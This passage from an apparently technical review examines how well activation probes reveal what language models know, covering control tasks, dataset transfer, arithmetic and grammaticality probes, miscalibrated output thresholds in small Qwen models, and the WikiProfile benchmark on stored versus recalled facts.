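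A linear probe got 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes did about equally well on the real tags, but the network could have reached its score largely by memorising.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the control task because its fixed random tags make it unnatural and best solved by pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task drops substantially when the activations come from a model with random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on how easily the activations let a probe identify the word, as well as on the probe itself.

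Control tasks are also less useful for truth probes than for probes that predict word tags. Control tasks work because the same words appear in training and testing. If the test questions are new, a probe can't predict their random labels, so the control probe scores 50% whatever its capacity. A more informative control keeps a suspected shortcut intact and randomises the rest. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, a probe could have predicted success from a state's position in the text alone. The control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. The real probes still beat the control probes, by an average of 0.28 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

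### New facts, new datasets and visible text

Testing a probe on new questions rules out memorised answers, but the probe may still rely on patterns specific to the dataset. For example, wrong answers in a benchmark may share a style, which a probe can learn and apply to new questions. Testing on other relations or datasets is stricter.

In an experiment by Armstrong and colleagues, the probe's advantage depended heavily on where its training questions came from. They computed a correctness direction from 50 labelled questions and tested it on TruthfulQA in three small models. The direction beat the output probabilities by 38 to 45 points when those questions came from TruthfulQA, but by only 5 to 13 points when they came from a set of science questions. The researchers conclude that models represent different kinds of correctness in different directions. But the same result would appear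 if the direction computed from TruthfulQA mainly captured what that dataset's wrong answers look like.

Other transfer results are mixed. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes on Llama-3.3-70B transferred well among five types of truth. Probes trained on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) did not transfer to those five, although a probe trained on all the domains together did well everywhere. A probe can therefore fail to transfer even when the model has a general signal.

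In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, M. R. Bhandari and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the shortcuts from the training data. They added the word "True" or "False" to each of a model's answers and trained the probe to predict whether the added word was the right verdict. Right and wrong answers appeared equally often with each word, so neither the answer nor the word alone predicted the label. Small non-linear probes reached AUCs of 0.69 to 0.76 on the training dataset and 0.57 to 0.74 on two others.

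The design doesn't rule out shortcuts as completely as Bhandari and colleagues suggest. If short answers are right more often, a non-linear probe can learn to associate short answers with "True" and long ones with "False". The results on other datasets are better evidence that the signal, though modest, isn't just an artefact.

A more direct check is to train a classifier on the visible text alone. Gekhman and colleagues did this for their probe, and the classifier performed at chance, but text-only classifiers have done better in comparisons with other probes. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reported that probes separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, while a classifier that saw only which words occurred in the question reached 0.87. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* found that ten visible features did at least as well as hidden-state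 probes on ordinary written answers.

A word list may miss patterns that a good reader of the text would notice, so *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) used a second language model for comparison. It predicted whether one model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's own activations or the second model's. Over all questions, the second model's activations usually worked about as well. However, on factual questions the two models were either both right or both wrong about 80% of the time, so a probe on one model can predict the other's success by predicting its own model's success.

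When Ashuach and colleagues restricted the test to questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on facts and none in mathematics. So some information about a model's factual recall is specific to that model. But this information is about whether the model will succeed, and a probe can predict failure without containing any information about the right answer. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge, and only secondarily whether the result is true.

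### Does the probe read the sum or add the numbers?

A probe might succeed on arithmetic questions by doing the arithmetic itself. The activations contain the numbers in the question, and a trained classifier could in principle learn to add them. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) tested this possibility on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B.

The model added two three-digit numbers, and the probes read the activation at the equals sign, just before the answer. One set of probes predicted the first digit the model would write, and another predicted the first digit of the correct sum. In the last layers, the best probes of each kind were more than 90% accurate. About half the model's answers in the sample were wrong, so the probes for the correct sum must have been right on at least 80% of the model's errors.

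To test whether the probes were doing the addition themselves, Sun and colleagues trained other probes to read the original numbers at layer 5. These identified the individual digits with 88% to 100% accuracy. If the first probes could add, they should have found the sum at layer 5 too, but they found it reliably only in much later layers. The researchers conclude that the probes probably refine partial and noisy information about the result that the model has already computed.

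That is a sensible reading, but the test is weaker than it looks. The 560 training sums may be enough for a probe to learn to recognise a digit but far too few for it to learn addition. However, the model has done most of the calculation by its later layers, so a probe there might need to learn only the last step. The probe may also have learned to correct typical mistakes. Nearly all the wrong sums had a wrong hundreds digit, while only 16% had a wrong units digit, and a probe could learn this pattern from a sample in which half the answers are wrong. A useful control would be to train the same probe on only the digits of the two numbers, using the same 560 examples.

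The choice of sample affects the size of the gap even more. The model made mistakes on only 1% of about 320,000 such sums. If the probe were also 90% accurate on ordinary sums, the model would be nine points more accurate than the probe. The experiment shows that a probe can often recover the correct digit when the model errs, but not that probes are better at addition than the model.

The error detectors built from these probes generalised from sums to word problems, where they spotted mistakes with about 85% accuracy without further training. Asking the model to redo the flagged steps corrected at most 11.8% of the errors.

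### The same sentence pairs for both

Research on grammar allows a cleaner comparison because the probe and the output can rank the same sentences. *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* (Li and Kim, 2026) tested 25 base models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters on minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ in one detail, such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump". The output passes if the model gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, and the probe passes if it gives that sentence a higher score.

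The probe was the average difference between the final-layer activations of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Its 1,600 training sentences came from linguistics papers and a textbook, and the test pairs came from a separate benchmark with 67 types of contrast. How the probe compared with the model's output depended on model size. The probe's score ranged from 13.4 points below the output's, in a small model, to 6.9 points above it. Some types of error were easier to detect with the probe in nearly every model, and others with the output.

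Li and Kim also checked that their probe wasn't just measuring how probable a sentence is. When they trained it on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, its accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points.

Whether the probe or the model's output does better can also depend on the metric. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained probes on ordinary English sentences and versions with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. On Dutch minimal pairs, Llama-3.1-8B's output probabilities picked the grammatical sentence 84% of the time and the probe 77%. Ranking all the same sentences together instead of comparing them in pairs gave the probe the higher AUC, 0.65 against 0.62.

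Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) explain why in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* A sentence's probability depends on its meaning as well as its grammar. The two sentences in a minimal pair mean nearly the same thing, so the difference in their probabilities mostly reflects grammar. When sentences are unrelated, differences in meaning outweigh the effect of grammar. A researcher who compared a probe with output probabilities only on unpaired sentences could therefore mistake the effect of a poorly chosen output score for hidden knowledge. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the output was better than the probe at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones.

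### Which gaps survive

Few published comparisons use the same candidates, metric and training for both the probe and the model's answer. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, the gaps between the two on SciQ and CREAK disappear for GPT2-XL when the model is fine-tuned on the probe's training data. The authors didn't fine-tune GPT-J, which had the largest gap, on CREAK.

In multiple choice, a better output score can remove an internal score's advantage without any training. In a version of their paper titled *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong and colleagues reported that their internal score beat the output by 10 to 32 points on science questions. The output score was the length-normalised probability of each option's text. When they also let the models choose a letter, the output beat the internal score on every knowledge benchmark. The internal score didn't help with written answers either. When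 they used it to choose among five answers that a model had generated, the chosen answer was right 35.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the model's greedy answer and 46.7% for picking a correct answer whenever there was one.

Hidden states usually add little to a strong baseline built from a model's outputs. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) combined several output signals into one error detector, then added hidden states. This raised the AUC by 0.03 for a Qwen model and 0.06 for a Llama model on multiple-choice questions, and by less than 0.005 for both on a task about whether identifiers exist. All four gains were statistically reliable. On the identifier task, the identity of the identifier alone gave an AUC of 0.98 for Qwen, which left little room for improvement.

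The gap Gekhman and colleagues found on factual questions is among the better supported. Their probe and P(True) ranked the same candidate answers and were scored by the same metric, and classifiers given only the text failed. But the probe was trained on 2,000 labelled questions, while P(True) came from a prompt without solved examples. Fine-tuning the model to judge answers true or false on the same 2,000 questions would show how much of the gap comes from this difference in training.

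## Checking whether the answer is already in the output probabilities

A model can answer YES to every statement and still give YES a higher probability for the true ones than for the false ones. Before concluding that a probe has found hidden knowledge, researchers can therefore check whether the output probabilities already separate true statements from false ones.

Gnaneswar Villuri, Hashmath Shaik and Alex Doboli apply this test in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They conclude that in a logic task, most of what a probe finds is already in the output probabilities, and that a small model answers badly mainly because its threshold is in the wrong place.

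### What gets lost between hidden state and answer

In forced choice, where the model may only pick YES or NO, its answer depends only on whether the logit margin *m* is above zero, and *m* depends only on the final hidden state *h*. This gives a chain with two steps:

hidden state *h* → margin *m* → answer

Neither step can add information. The hidden state *h* determines the margin *m*, which determines the answer, but neither step is reversible, because many different hidden states give the same margin, and margins of 0.1 and 10 both give YES. The best possible prediction of the truth from *h* is therefore at least as good as the best one from *m*, which is at least as good as the best one from the answer.

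This holds only for the best possible predictor, so a particular probe can still do worse than the margin. The chain also doesn't cover free-form replies, in which a model may write neither word.

A model's answers can be no better than guessing because of miscalibration, misalignment or absence. In miscalibration, the margins contain the verdict but the answers don't reflect it. In misalignment, the hidden state contains the verdict but the margins don't. In absence, the hidden state doesn't contain it either. A new prompt may be enough to correct the answers in the case of miscalibration, because it can shift the margins relative to zero.

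### A model that always answers YES

Villuri and colleagues wrote out 30 logical arguments of 8 to 16 steps in 20 subject areas each, making 600 texts. They gave the model the premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked it to say in one word whether the conclusion followed. They tested each text twice, once with the valid conclusion and once with a foil, an invalid conclusion that differed by a single edit. Most foils (527 of 600) turned a positive statement into a negative one or the reverse. Others swapped two things in the sentence, such as the application that builds successfully and the module that counts as tested.

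Qwen3-0.6B, a chat model with 0.6 billion parameters, answered YES all 1,200 times and so got exactly half right. It also answered YES to another 503 foils that the researchers generated with fixed rules. Changing the order of the options made no difference.

The margin still had an AUC of 0.887, and a logistic-regression probe on layer 18 reached 0.964. The researchers trained the probe on 29 argument structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until each of the 30 had been held out once.

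All 1,200 margins were positive, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. The researchers therefore fitted a new threshold on 29 structures and applied it to the thirtieth. Changing only the threshold raised accuracy from 50.0% to 81.0%. The fitted threshold was about 2.93, and e^2.93 is about 19, so the new rule answers NO whenever YES is less than about 19 times as probable as NO. The model gives YES a much higher probability than NO even for most foils, but the gap is smaller than for valid conclusions.

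Setting the threshold at the median margin, so that half the answers are YES, also gave 81.0% and needs no labelled examples. But it requires knowing that half the conclusions are valid, and users rarely know this about their own questions. A common alternative estimates the bias by putting a meaningless placeholder where the content would go. It reached only 55.9%, because the estimate varied by two standard deviations depending on the placeholder.

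A threshold fitted to one phrasing of the question also worked less well on others. Accuracy was 77% to 83% when the two phrasings had similar offsets, and 63% to 75% when the offsets differed by two standard deviations. This repair would therefore need a representative batch of questions for each prompt.

### How well the output direction fits

The margin reads the hidden state along a single output direction, *u*, and another direction might separate valid conclusions from foils more cleanly.

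Signal-detection theory offers a way to measure this. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains, the theory distinguishes sensitivity, written d′, from the criterion. Sensitivity is the distance between the evidence for the two classes in units of their spread, and the criterion is where the threshold sits relative to their midpoint. The usual way to calculate sensitivity from a set of answers is

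d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

where H is the share of valid conclusions that the model accepts, FA is the share of foils it accepts, and z is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For a model that always answers YES, both shares are 1 and both z values are infinite, so the formula gives no result. Its sensitivity can only be measured from the margins.

In the 0.6B model, the separation along the model's own output direction was 1.72, or 75% of the 2.28 along the probe's direction. In Qwen3-4B, both were 3.74. The smaller model's output direction is therefore somewhat worse than the probe's, while the larger model's is about as good as the best direction the probe could find.

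Even in the 4B model, the cosine between *u* and the line joining the two class averages was only 0.26. The fit can still be good because *u* can point partly along dimensions in which the hidden states barely vary during this task, and those dimensions hardly affect the ranking.

### What changes in larger models

| Measurement | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free-form reply | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
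| Accuracy, forced choice | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Share of margins above zero | 100% | 46.5% | 53.1% |
| AUC of margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's lead over margin (95% interval) | 0.076 (0.057 to 0.096) | 0.010 (0.001 to 0.019) | 0.008 (0.000 to 0.019) |
| Accuracy with fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

In the two larger models, the threshold is already close to optimal, so fitting a new one barely changes forced-choice accuracy. The probe also outperforms the margin by much less in these models.

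The 8B model's free-form replies are less accurate than the 4B model's because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO, not because of its threshold. The researchers counted these replies as wrong; the rest were right 93.7% of the time. Reading the YES and NO logits instead of the text raised accuracy. Villuri and colleagues attribute the improvement from 84.8% to 94.2% to calibrated decoding, but forced choice reaches 94.3% without any calibration. Comparing a probe only with free-form replies could have made these formatting failures look like hidden knowledge.

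With the 4B model, the probe was still right on 52 of the 82 trials (63.4%) that the model got wrong. Its overall accuracy was 95.0%, so it must also have been wrong on about 30 trials that the model got right.

The small model's offset was present before post-training. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B also answered YES nearly every time, with a margin AUC of 0.91 and an offset of 2.6 standard deviations. The 4B base model had almost no offset and an accuracy of 91.4%. Post-training may have increased the small model's offset from 2.6 to 4.6 standard deviations, but the two offsets are not directly comparable because they were measured with different kinds of prompt. The base model's prompt was written as a text to complete, and with that prompt the chat version's margin AUC fell to 0.60.

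### Moving the threshold by changing the prompt

If a misplaced threshold is the main problem, changing the prompt should affect accuracy mostly by shifting the margins up or down, with little change in their order. Villuri and colleagues tested this with five models from three families, three phrasings of the question, four pairs of answer labels and two orders of the options, or 120 combinations in all. In the 90 combinations whose labels were words with a suitable meaning, such as YES and NO, accuracy fell as the offset grew. The rank correlation was −0.93, where −1 would mean that a larger offset always went with lower accuracy.

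Some of this correlation is arithmetic. If the margins follow a normal distribution and their average is two standard deviations above zero, only about 2% of answers will be NO. With equal numbers of valid conclusions and foils, accuracy then can't exceed about 52%, however well the margins rank valid conclusions above foils. The better evidence is that each model's margin AUC varied two to eight times less across prompts than its accuracy. Fitting a threshold for each prompt reduced the standard deviation of the 4B model's accuracy across prompts from 10.7 to 2.2 percentage points.

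Solved examples in the prompt also seem to work largely by moving the threshold. With four examples, the small model's offset fell from 4.64 standard deviations to 0.01, and its accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.9%, while its margin AUC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893. The rank correlation between the old and new margins was 0.79. It would have been 1 if the examples had only shifted every margin by the same amount, so they also changed how the model ranked individual conclusions, though without making the ranking much better overall.

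Letting the small model reason in writing for up to 2,048 tokens raised its accuracy to 90.2%, compared with 81.0% using a fitted threshold and 89.8% for the probe without any written reasoning. The written reasoning may have let the model work out answers that it had not reached when it had to reply at once.

### When the output ranks the answers backwards

The other 30 combinations used arbitrary letters, such as "B" for a conclusion that follows and "A" for one that doesn't. In the larger models, this sometimes reversed the ranking. With one order of the options, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03, meaning that it ranked foils above valid conclusions 97% of the time. Changing the threshold can't correct a reversed ranking, so accuracy stayed at about 50% even with a fitted threshold.

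A reversed ranking doesn't fit any of the three diagnoses well. The margin contains nearly all the information needed, so swapping the two answers is enough to repair it, without access to the hidden states. Villuri and colleagues think the model reaches the right verdict but attaches it to the wrong letter. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) similarly divides multiple-choice answering into two stages, in which a model selects the content of an answer and then connects it to a symbol.

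Rankings can also be backwards when the labels are ordinary words. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a human or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, with a median d′ of 2.66 on newspaper segments, but the models' own answer probabilities often ranked the texts at or below chance. For the chat version of Qwen3 8B, d′ on the newspaper segments was −1.01, equivalent to an AUC of about 0.24. Laubrock notes that a threshold account can't explain such results, because a shift that affects all texts equally can't reverse their order.

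Many of these models also had a badly placed threshold. In 23 of 36 conditions, they gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. Correcting the threshold would not have fixed their ranking of the texts, which was useless or misleading.

It isn't clear that these models had a correct verdict, though. On the chat messages, most of the post-trained models treated long words and frequent nouns as signs of AI writing, but in these texts they were signs of human writing. The models may have associated the wrong features with AI writing, while the probes learned the right ones from their labels. Classifiers that used only word frequencies did at least as well as the probes.

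Laubrock also tested negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes identified the true statements almost perfectly in every model, but several base models did not use this information in their answers. This result is closer to what the misaligned-output explanation predicts.

### Logic or plausibility?

A probe may be able to recognise a foil without using logic. Negating a sensible sentence often produces an odd one, so a probe that detects odd sentences would do well on this task. To measure this, Villuri and colleagues removed the premises and trained a probe on the hidden states for the conclusion alone. Its AUC was 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the premises included. On negations, the AUC without the premises was 0.933.

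Foils that swap the roles of two things are a better test, because the invalid sentence uses the same words as the valid one and is about as plausible. On these foils, the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. Simpler methods based on the text also did much worse than the full probe. Counting the words that the conclusion shared with the premises gave an AUC of 0.759, and a separate text-encoding model gave 0.642.

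So the hidden states reflect whether the conclusion follows from the premises. But the researchers removed the premises only for the probe, so the margin's AUC of 0.887 could depend heavily on how plausible the conclusions sound. If so, the fitted threshold mostly helps the model reject conclusions that sound implausible.

The second task avoids this problem. An ant starts at the centre of a grid and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two units up, and the model has to judge whether a given final position is correct. Every false position is the true end point of another path with the same number of moves, so true and false positions look alike. A probe given only the position did no better than chance.

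Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, its margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe had an AUC of 0.581, so a new threshold or a probe could recover almost nothing. This is a useful check on the method because it shows that a trained probe doesn't automatically find a hidden answer when the model can't do the task.

On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587, only a little better than guessing, and the probe reached 0.704. The probe's lead of 0.118 is larger than its lead on the logic task, so a misplaced threshold can't be the main explanation here. In this task, which has the cleanest controls, much of what a probe can find is missing from the small model's output. In Qwen3-1.7B, however, the margin reached 0.799, and a fitted threshold raised accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%, so a misplaced threshold is a better explanation for that model.

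### Probes on written answers

Villuri and colleagues also had models write the conclusion themselves and used probes to predict whether it was correct. They compared the probes with a classifier that used only ten visible features of the answer, including its length, format and completeness.

The result depended partly on how the answers were graded. When an answer counted as correct if it shared enough keywords with the true conclusion, the ten features had an AUC of 0.870 on new arguments and the probe had 0.856. Two language models then judged the answers more carefully, which reduced the share counted as correct from 15.7% to 5.5%. With these stricter labels, the features reached 0.947 for the 4B model and the probe 0.818, and combining the two gave no improvement.

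The explanation is that these models mostly failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, which are easy to spot. Even before the model had written anything, four features of the problem's difficulty, such as the number of premises, predicted success better than any probe.

This shows that a probe's success on written answers is weak evidence of hidden knowledge unless a classifier based on the visible text does worse. The hidden states may still contain further information.

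How much a probe seems to add also depends on how much of the model's output the baseline uses. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, adding hidden states to an output-based error detector raised the AUC for a Llama model on multiple-choice questions by 0.060. The gain was only 0.039 when the detector also used the model's full response.

### From judging an answer to recalling one

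The logic and maze tasks are synthetic and in English, and Villuri and colleagues tested no model with more than 8 billion parameters. They moved the threshold only after the model had produced its logits and didn't look for where in the network the offset arises, so it's unclear what pushes the small model towards YES.

A more serious limit is that the prompt always includes the answer the model has to judge. When someone asks who wrote a book, there is no pair of logits whose difference measures whether the model encodes the author's name. The model has to produce one name out of a great many, and a better threshold won't help if the right name never becomes a likely candidate.

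Even when the model is shown the candidate answers, a margin doesn't always perform as well as a probe. The probe that Gekhman and colleagues trained on factual questions ranked candidates better than P(True) in all twelve comparisons. A constant offset can't explain this difference, because it wouldn't change the ranking.

P(True) may still have understated what the output contained. The prompt used the letter A for a correct answer and B for an incorrect one, and arbitrary letters spoiled the larger models' margins in the logic task. P(True) was the best of the three output scores, so the letters can't have reversed its ranking in general, but they could have made it less reliable. Repeating the comparison with the words YES and NO would show whether the letters had this effect.

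## Separating stored facts from recalled facts by questioning alone

Probes need a model's activations, and the threshold tests in the previous section need its output probabilities. Companies that sell access to closed models such as GPT-5 withhold the activations and usually the probabilities too, but outsiders can still question the models. If a model gives a fact correctly in one context and gets it wrong in another, it has stored the fact but failed to recall it in the second context, unless the first context gave the answer away.

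Calderon and colleagues built the WikiProfile benchmark on this idea. They conclude that the best models store nearly all the facts in it but often fail to recall them. About half of the gap between storage and recall comes from questions that ask for the facts in reverse. Some of the rest may come from using a stricter rule to count a fact as recalled than to count it as stored.

### Ten questions about one fact

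WikiProfile contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, each linking two entities. The entity that appears first in the article is the subject, and the other is the object. For example, one fact is that three former members of the group Friends Again formed the band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The band is the subject and Paterson is the object.

Two tasks test whether a model has encoded the fact. In one, the model receives the article's text up to Paterson's name and has to continue it. In the other, it receives nearly the same text followed by a question about the bassist's name. The second task is included because chat models don't always continue a document as expected.

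Four questions then test whether the model can give the fact without the article. Two direct questions ask for the bassist, one worded closely to the article and one more conversationally. Two reverse questions ask for the band. The last four are multiple-choice versions of these, each with three wrong options.

The team used Gemini 2.5 Pro to choose the facts, write the questions and use web search to identify questions with more than one right answer. They also hand-checked 237 facts for which four leading models had all failed the same question, and removed 43. In a sample of 50 facts that three of the four models got wrong, they found three more errors, so bad questions probably account for a small share of the failures.

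Thirteen models answered every question eight times with thinking (written reasoning before the answer) and eight times without it, which gave about 4.5 million responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also one of the thirteen, graded them. The grade of a question *q* is

g(q) = correct responses / (correct + incorrect responses)

and a model passes the question if g(q) is above 0.5.

### The five profiles

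A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of the two encoding tasks without thinking. It counts as known if the model passes all four open questions. This gives five profiles:

- Encoding failure: not encoded, and not known even with thinking.
- Recall failure: encoded, but not known even with thinking.
- Recall with thinking: encoded, but known only with thinking.
- Direct recall: encoded, and known without thinking.
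- Inference without encoding: not encoded, but known with thinking, perhaps through a good guess or a deduction from other facts.

The table gives the percentage of facts with each profile for seven of the models.

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Recall with thinking | Direct recall | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 | 0.3 |
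| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.5 | 11.4 | 12.6 | 73.2 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 17.9 | 56.6 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 19.6 | 10.3 | 65.7 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

GPT-5 and the two Gemini 3 models encode 95% to 98% of the facts. But without thinking, they fail to recall 24% to 34% of all the facts despite having encoded them.

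Newer models have since appeared, but an August 2026 summary by Calderon and colleagues still covered the same 13, so these percentages may not hold for current models.

### Either of two against all of four

The two criteria are very unequal. Suppose that a model passes each question with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, whether or not the question comes with the article's text. The shares of encoded and known facts would then be

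encoded: 1 − 0.1² = 99%

known: 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

That is a gap of 33 points, about the size of GPT-5's, even though stored facts are no harder for this model to recall than to reproduce. Real questions about the same fact aren't independent, so this calculation doesn't prove that GPT-5's gap is an artefact. But it does mean that we can't work out from the headline figures how much harder recall is.

The study reports results for direct and reverse questions separately, which allows a better comparison. The next table shows the percentage of encoded facts that models fail to recall without thinking. The last column is calculated from the other three, and all figures are approximate.

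| Model | Fails any of the four questions | Fails a direct question | Fails a reverse question | Fails in both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.4 | 13.1 | 18.8 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.7 | 11.1 | 17.0 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5 | 35.4 | 17.0 | 26.0 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.3 | 14.1 | 22.6 | 5.4 |

In both the encoding tasks and the direct questions, the answer is the object, so the fairest comparison leaves out the reverse questions. Without them, the gap shrinks by about half. For GPT-5, it falls from 35% of encoded facts to 17%.

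Even then, a model has to pass both direct questions to count as recalling a fact, but only one of the encoding tasks to count as encoding it. If passing either direct question were enough, GPT-5 would recall between 83% and 100% of encoded facts. It would be 83% if GPT-5 failed both wordings whenever it failed one, and about 99% if its failures on the two were independent. Pass rates for each wording would narrow this range.

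Calderon and colleagues tried pass marks other than 0.5 and found that their main conclusions held. But this only changed how often a model had to be right on each question, not how many questions it had to pass.

### Rare facts

The same problem affects the results on rare facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed 20% of pages with facts from the most-viewed 20%. GPT-5 encoded 90.7% of the rare facts and 98.4% of the popular ones, a gap of under 8 points. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 52.9% of the rare ones and 77.8% of the popular ones, a gap of about 25 points. The researchers conclude that models have stored most rare facts and that the main difficulty is accessing them.

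However, the scoring rules alone could produce much of this contrast. If a model passed each question independently, 85% of the time for rare facts and 94% for popular ones, it would encode 97.8% of the rare facts and 99.6% of the popular ones, but know only 52% and 78%. The 9-point difference per question becomes a 2-point gap in encoding and a 26-point gap in knowing. GPT-5's recall figures are very close to these, but its encoding gap is larger than calculated. Rare facts are clearly harder for these models, but the difficulty may not lie mostly in recall.

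### Reversed questions and multiple choice

Reverse questions are harder than direct ones, which is an example of the reversal curse that Lukas Berglund and colleagues described in 2024. A model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that gives B and asks for A. The scoring rules can't explain the difference, because a model has to pass both wordings in either direction.

In multiple choice, the disadvantage disappears. The table shows the percentage of encoded facts for which a model passed both wordings without thinking.

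| Model | Direct, open | Reverse, open | Direct, multiple choice | Reverse, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.0 | 74.0 | 86.0 | 90.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.9 | 77.4 | 85.1 | 92.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.9 | 83.0 | 96.2 | 96.0 |

Reverse multiple-choice questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have stored the link between the two entities in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall. The pattern also holds when they include facts that a model hasn't encoded, and when they compare only answers of the same type, such as people or places.

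However, a model could pass the reverse multiple-choice questions without a link from Paterson to the band. When "Love and Money" is among the options, the model can go from the band to its bassist, which is the direction it learned, and check whether the name matches. The wrong options may also be easier to rule out. In this example, one of them is Friends Again, which appears in the question as the musicians' former group.

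Other research suggests that the reverse link may be missing. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) cites an earlier proof that, in a simplified one-layer model, training on "A is B" strengthens the connection from A to B but not the one from B to A. The probability of the forward answer approaches 1, while the reverse answer stays no more likely than a random guess. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) compared training methods that reduce the reversal curse and found that models learned to answer reverse questions only when training explicitly made them predict the entity those questions ask for. The models' internal representations were consistent with two separate entries for each fact, one per direction.

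If that is also true of the models tested on WikiProfile, they can encode a fact in only one direction. The encoding tasks test only the forward direction, so some of the "recall failures" on reverse questions could occur because the model never stored the fact in the form the question requires.

The multiple-choice results also only partly support the idea that recognition is easier than recall. Gemini 3 Flash does better in multiple choice in both directions, but on direct questions GPT-5 gains only 3 points and GPT-4.1 gains nothing. Their large gains are on reverse questions, where the options let them use the forward link.

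### Does the source text give the answer away?

The encoding tasks supply the article's opening text, so a model that has never encountered the fact might work out a plausible answer from the period, the place and the other names mentioned there.

Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that are easy to guess. Their instructions reject "South Africa" as the object of a sentence saying that an airline is based in Johannesburg. Gemma 3 1B passed an encoding task for only 14% of facts, so a small model can rarely guess the answer from the text. A stronger model may guess more answers from the same clues. Researchers could test this with articles about events that happened after a model's training data ends. The model can't have stored those facts, so any correct answers would have to come from the text.

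In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) used a much smaller clue. They gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. On English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors. But even a first token narrows down the possible answers. Someone who learns that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without knowing the fact.

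To separate the two effects, the researchers paired questions with the same type of answer. They gave the model each question with the first token of its own answer and with the first token of its partner's answer, choosing pairs in which the model had rated the two tokens about equally likely. In the four models they tested this way, the wrong token changed the answer about as often as the right one. However, the models continued the right token more confidently in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance.

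The type of answer and the initial probability can't explain the preference, so the models had stored something about the correct answer. But the preference is modest, and a first token can correct an answer partly by narrowing the choice. A paragraph of source text contains far more information than one token, and WikiProfile has no comparable control for the effect of that information.

### What thinking recovers

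Extra reasoning might help a model recall a fact it has stored but can't reach, and should help much less if the fact isn't stored. In models trained to reason before answering, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled, compared with at most 20% of those not stored. For GPT-5, the figures were about 64% and 17%.

Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations. Thinking might make the responses more varied, so that at least one of the eight is right more often. It might let the model deduce the answer from other facts. Or it might help the model recall the fact itself.

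More varied responses could raise the number of correct ones from none to two out of eight, but variety couldn't make a model answer correctly nearly every time. In most of the models trained to reason, thinking also increased the share of questions answered correctly almost every time, so variety can't be the whole explanation. Variety could explain the results for the Gemma 3 models with 4 billion or more parameters, which reasoned only because the prompt told them to. In those models, thinking increased the number of questions answered correctly at least once but reduced the number answered correctly consistently.

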